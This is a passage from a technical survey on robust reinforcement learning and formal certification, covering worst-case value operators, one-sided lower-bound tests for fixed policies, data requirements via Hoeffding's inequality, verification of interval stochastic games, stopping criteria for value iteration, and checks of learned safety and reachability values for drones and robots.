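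Kim and Sreenath use their network for the penalty β to train against uncertain dynamics. Errors in β are safe because they only lower the estimated value, but the method also uses sampled next states to estimate an average inside a logarithm, which biases the result upward. In the earlier example with next states worth 10, 6 and 1, the worst average is 3.40, while estimates from a single sampled state average 4.38 at the same β. Larger samples reduce this bias but do not remove it.

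The next states come from a group of simulators with different physical parameters. Kim and Sreenath say the guarantee extends beyond these simulators. However, if each simulator is deterministic, the Kullback–Leibler ball contains only mixtures of the simulators' outcomes, so a friction coefficient between two simulated values may lead to a state that no model in the ball allows.

### Why contraction still matters for training

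A critic, the network that estimates values, learns by moving its estimates towards targets computed from those same estimates. If the exact equation had several solutions, as some undiscounted equations do, even a perfectly trained critic could settle on a wrong one. Contraction guarantees a single solution, and the residual bound also holds, so reducing the residual in every state leads towards the right answer. This is a good reason to train on a contractive target, even when the training itself has no convergence guarantee.

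Nie and colleagues tested whether the target matters by training a version of their method with the ordinary critic in place of the worst-case one. In Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, the full method scored 2,575 under the strongest attack and this version scored 1,852, a difference of more than three standard errors. In Walker2d the scores were 1,936 and 1,415. The paper highlights this 37 per cent gain, but the difference is only about one standard error. The full method scored 4,705 in Walker2d without attacks. The attacker was a trained network, so the true worst case may be lower than 1,936.

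### A one-sided test for a fixed policy

Fix the maximiser's policy π, and write L for the earlier operator T_π, in which the minimiser and Nature respond as well as they can:

(Lv)(s) = min over b of Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a, b) + γ inf Σ P(s′) v(s′) ]

The first sum runs over the maximiser's actions a, and the infimum over the distributions in U(s, a, b). Computing L does not require solving any matrix games, because only the minimiser still has an action to choose. Like T, L is a monotone gamma-contraction, and its fixed point is the policy's guarantee V_π.

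Suppose that Lv ≥ v in every state. Applying L to both sides gives L²v ≥ Lv ≥ v, and by repetition every further iterate is at least v. The iterates converge to V_π, so

V_π ≥ v

and the inequality Lv ≥ v is a certificate for the policy. The proof does not depend on where v came from. It may be the output of a neural network, a rough calculation or a guess. The policy need not be optimal, or greedy for v, as the equilibrium bound from the residual requires.

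If the maximiser of the uncertain running system plays A and B equally often, the update is again (Lv)(running) = 1 + 0.54 v(running). The failed state has value 0 and passes the test. For the running state, 2.1 passes because 1 + 0.54 × 2.1 = 2.134, which is above 2.1. The policy therefore guarantees at least 2.1, and the exact guarantee is 2.17 to two decimal places.

A learned v will often fail the test by a little. If Lv ≥ v − e in every state, subtract the constant e/(1 − γ) from v and call the result w. Since L discounts constants,

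Lw = Lv − γe/(1 − γ) ≥ v − e − γe/(1 − γ) = w

so w passes and is a lower bound. In the running system, v = 2.3 gives Lv = 2.242 and fails by 0.058. The deduction is 0.58, so this estimate certifies only 1.72, although it is just 0.13 too high.

The deduction grows quickly as γ approaches one. In the table, the estimate for the running state is always 0.1 too high.

| Discount factor | True guarantee | Estimate | Fails by | Certified bound |
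|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.17 | 2.27 | 0.046 | 1.81 |
| 0.99 | 2.46 | 2.56 | 0.041 | −1.50 |
| 0.999 | 2.50 | 2.60 | 0.040 | −37.5 |

The last two bounds are useless, since the maximiser earns 1 on the first step alone. The deduction is large because it allows for the same failure at every step forever, but the running system soon fails and then produces no more errors.

Knowing more about the system tightens the bound. The failed state is known to be worth exactly 0, so only the running state needs a deduction. At γ = 0.9 this deduction is 0.058/(1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.126, which lowers 2.3 to the true value of 2.17. Applying L a few more times also helps, because each application multiplies e by at most γ. After ten applications to 2.3, the general rule certifies 2.173, while the exact value is 2.174.

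### Adding the uncertainty in the data

The certificate assumes that the true model lies in the uncertainty set. Suppose the staying probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 are estimates from n trials of each pair of actions. By Hoeffding's inequality, one such estimate is off by more than 0.1 with probability at most 2e^(−0.02n). There are four pairs, so by the union bound the probability that at least one estimate is that far off is at most four times that, 8e^(−0.02n), which falls below 0.05 at n = 254.

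With 254 trials per pair, or 1,016 in all, we can be 95 per cent confident that every true probability is within 0.1 of its estimate and that the half-and-half policy guarantees at least 2.1. Only staying probabilities that are lower than estimated can hurt the maximiser. Counting only those errors halves the sum and reduces the requirement to 220 trials per pair.

The confidence level applies to the model rather than to one policy, so the same data can both train and certify a policy, or certify any number of policies. A regret guarantee, by contrast, covers an average over training episodes. The trials have to come from the system where the policy will run, because simulator data give confidence only about the simulator.

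Larger systems need more data per triple, but not enormously more. The total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of next states. With ten possible next states, there are 1,022 such sets, excluding the empty set and the set of all ten. If the system has 1,000 triples of a state and two actions, the same argument requires 842 trials of each triple to bring every distance within 0.1.

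### Why a sample of states is not enough

The inequality has to hold in every state; holding in nearly every state is not enough. For example, a game might have a million states and γ = 0.9. In all but one of them, the maximiser earns 1 per step and the minimiser can move play to any state. The remaining state is a trap, with reward 0 and no way out. A network assigns the value 10 to every state.

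In each ordinary state, Lv = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the test succeeds. In the trap, Lv = 9, so the test fails by 1. The minimiser will move play to the trap at once, which makes the ordinary states worth 1 instead of 10. But a random sample of 10,000 states misses the trap with probability 99 per cent, and the average squared residual, the usual training loss for a critic, is one millionth.

A larger sample makes it more likely that the exceptions are rare, but rare exceptions can still matter because an opponent decides where play goes. The largest failure over all states is e = 1. With this value, the general rule lowers the estimate from 10 to 0, which is a correct bound.

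### Exact verification of interval games

A computer can go through every state of a finite-state model. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, do this for games with simultaneous moves in which every transition probability lies in an interval. They extended PRISM-games, a program that checks properties such as "the drone reaches its target with probability at least 0.95, whatever other aircraft do".

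He and Parker use robust value iteration for the shared worst case, finding Nature's choices with a greedy procedure and solving each matrix game with a linear program. The table shows the largest games they solved in each of four benchmark families, on a laptop-class processor with 16 GB of memory.

| Benchmark | States | Average number of actions, each side | Seconds, exact probabilities | Seconds, intervals |
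|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming of radio signals | 1,623 | 2.49 and 2.49 | 1.46 | 2.37 |
| Robot coordination | 20,450 | 2.68 and 2.68 | 16.22 | 31.73 |
| User-centric network | 104,897 | 2.31 and 1.92 | 3,525.67 | 3,729.40 |
| Aloha network protocol | 2,237,981 | 1.00001 and 1.00002 | 4,669.54 | 4,260.59 |

Adding intervals at most roughly doubled the time. The Aloha model has over two million states, but almost none of them gives either player a choice. The network with 104,897 states is a better guide to what is feasible when players have choices, and larger versions of it exceeded the two-hour limit.

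Some of the published values are not worst cases for the named player. In the robot benchmark, one robot tries to minimise an expected cost, and adding intervals lowers the result from 13.15 to 12.84. A worst case for that robot cannot be below the nominal value, because the nominal model is in the uncertainty set, so nature seems to have helped the robot. In the jamming benchmark, a user maximises the probability of getting enough messages through, and the value falls from 0.77 to 0.71, which is consistent with a worst case for the user.

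The method also requires every transition to be either impossible in all models or possible in all of them. The uncertain running system does not meet this requirement, since the failure probability of matching actions ranges from 0 to 0.2. Raising the lower limit to 0.001 would fix this without affecting the maximiser's guarantee. Declaring a transition impossible is riskier, because even after 254 trials without a failure, a failure probability of 1.1 per cent is still compatible with the data at the 95 per cent level.

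### When to stop without a discount factor

The infinite-horizon properties in He and Parker have no discount factor, and the program iterates "until convergence". Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, point out that programs usually stop when two successive estimates are close, and that the result can then be arbitrarily imprecise. Suppose that at each step play reaches the target with probability 0.0000005, ends in failure with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. Play eventually reaches the target with probability 0.5. But the first round of value iteration from zero changes the estimate by only 0.0000005, so a program with a tolerance of one millionth stops there.

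That estimate is still a correct lower bound, which is enough for a player who wants to reach the target. A player who wants to keep a failure probability low needs an upper bound, and an example from the same paper shows that starting the iteration at 1 may not provide one.

A player is hiding from an opponent who has one snowball, and wants to get home dry. If the player runs while the opponent throws, the player gets wet. If the opponent throws while the player hides, the player gets home dry. If the player runs while the opponent waits, the player gets home dry, falls and gets wet, or makes no progress, each with probability 1/3. The value of hiding is 0.5, but every number from 0.5 to 1 is a fixed point, so upper estimates that start at 1 stay at 1.

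The one-sided test goes wrong for the same reason. A player who always hides never gets home if the opponent always waits, so always hiding guarantees a probability of 0. But (Lv)(hiding) = min(1, v(hiding)), so v = 1 passes the test. If getting home brings a single reward of 1 and γ is below one, v = 1 fails the test by 1 − γ, and the corrected bound is exactly 0.

Grobelna and colleagues analyse the groups of states in which the players can keep play going forever, and use them to correct the upper estimates. Their algorithm stops when the upper and lower estimates differ by no more than the permitted error. Two earlier stopping rules for these games had turned out to be wrong. The algorithm can still take a doubly exponential number of rounds in the worst case.

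*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) corrects the test for problems with one decision-maker and known probabilities. Fixing the maximiser's policy in a known game leaves the minimiser with such a problem. By a theorem of Knaster and Tarski, if Lv ≥ v for a monotone operator L, then v is a lower bound on the *greatest* fixed point of L. The probability of reaching a target is the least fixed point, which may be smaller, so the paper adds a rank for each state, which must be finite wherever v is positive. For every action of the minimiser, some possible next state must have a lower rank, so play cannot avoid the target forever. No such ranks exist for the policy of always hiding.

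Programs can also give wrong results because of bugs, rounding errors or faulty linear-programming software. A separate checker only has to confirm the inequalities, which is much simpler than finding v. Chatterjee and colleagues proved their certificates sound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, generated a verified checker from the proofs, and used it to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection.

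### Safety values and checks after training

Robots have continuous states, so no program can list them. Some methods instead learn a value whose sign separates safe starting points from unsafe ones. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, measure safety by a margin h(x), which is negative in forbidden states. The safety value V(x) is the smallest margin that ever occurs after a start at x, under the best control and the worst disturbance. It satisfies

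V(x) = min { h(x), max over controls of min over disturbances of V(x′) }

where x′ is the next state. Without discounting, the right-hand side is monotone but not a contraction.

A one-sided test still works here because the safety value is the greatest fixed point. Suppose that, under a fixed policy, v(x) ≤ h(x) in every state and v never decreases from one step to the next, whatever the disturbance. Then v(x₀) ≤ v(xₜ) ≤ h(xₜ) at every time t, so play that starts where v is at least 0 remains safe forever.

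To obtain a contraction for training, Li, Hu and colleagues replace the right-hand side by

(1 − γ)h(x) + γ min { h(x), max min V(x′) }

This operator is a monotone γ-contraction, and its fixed point approaches V as γ tends to one. For any fixed γ, however, the fixed point can overestimate V and so classify unsafe states as safe. Applying the operator to the true V gives (1 − γ)h(x) + γV(x), which is at least V(x) because V never exceeds h. By the one-sided inequality, the fixed point is then also at least V.

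For example, let the margin be 1 for k steps and −1 from then on, whatever the controller does. The true safety value is −1, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γᵏ. The discounted value is positive if the failure is seven or more steps away at γ = 0.9, or 69 or more steps away at γ = 0.99.

In the experiments, the learned safe set for a simple moving mass closely matched the known one. In two control tasks, the trained policies had no safety violations against the learned adversary. That adversary is another network, so the absence of violations again does not establish a lower bound.

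Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, avoid the error in the sign. Their task is to reach a target while respecting constraints on the way. With r(x) positive in the target and c(x) positive where the constraints hold, the operator is

max over controls of min over disturbances of min { c(x), max { r(x), γV(x′) } }

Discounting multiplies every margin by a positive number, so it never changes the margin's sign. For every γ between 0 and 1, the fixed point is positive exactly in the states from which the controller can succeed.

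Learning the fixed point is still difficult. At γ = 0.95, a margin of 1 that is 100 steps away is discounted to only 0.006, while states that stay within the constraints but never reach the target have value 0. A small error in the network is enough to confuse these states with ones that reach the target late. Li, Lee and colleagues therefore check starting points after training rather than trust the learned set.

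The check simulates the learned policy without disturbances and records its controls. It then bounds how far any disturbance, or any start within distance ε of the simulated one, can push the state from the recorded path. If changes in the state grow by at most a factor K per step, and a disturbance shifts the next state by at most m, the distance after t steps is at most

Kᵗε + m(1 + K + … + Kᵗ⁻¹)

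If all states within this distance satisfy the constraints up to some step t and are in the target at step t, the whole neighbourhood of the starting point passes the check. A second version of the check uses convex optimisation to get tighter bounds. Neither version needs the learned value to be accurate.

In a simulated race between two drones, with a 12-dimensional state, the policy succeeded from 88.89 per cent of the starts sampled in the learned set and from all of those sampled in the set certified by the second check. The disturbances in this test were random, so the policy failed from some starts in the learned set even without a worst-case opponent.

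The certificate covers only the recorded controls, not the policy that reacts to what happens. The check is therefore conservative, since the recorded controls do not correct for disturbances. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, K is 1.01, m is 0.005, and the target lies between −2 and −1. A controller that reacts can reach the target from any permitted point below 0.5. With ε = 0.01, the first check can certify only starting points below about −0.27, because on paths longer than 67 steps the possible deviation exceeds half the width of the target.

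The computation for each check grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions, but the number of neighbourhoods needed to cover a region grows exponentially. Covering a 12-dimensional cube of side 1 with a regular grid of neighbourhoods of radius 0.1 takes about 10¹⁵ of them. Li, Lee and colleagues therefore also propose checking the neighbourhood of the system's current state while it operates, which their program can do ten times per second.
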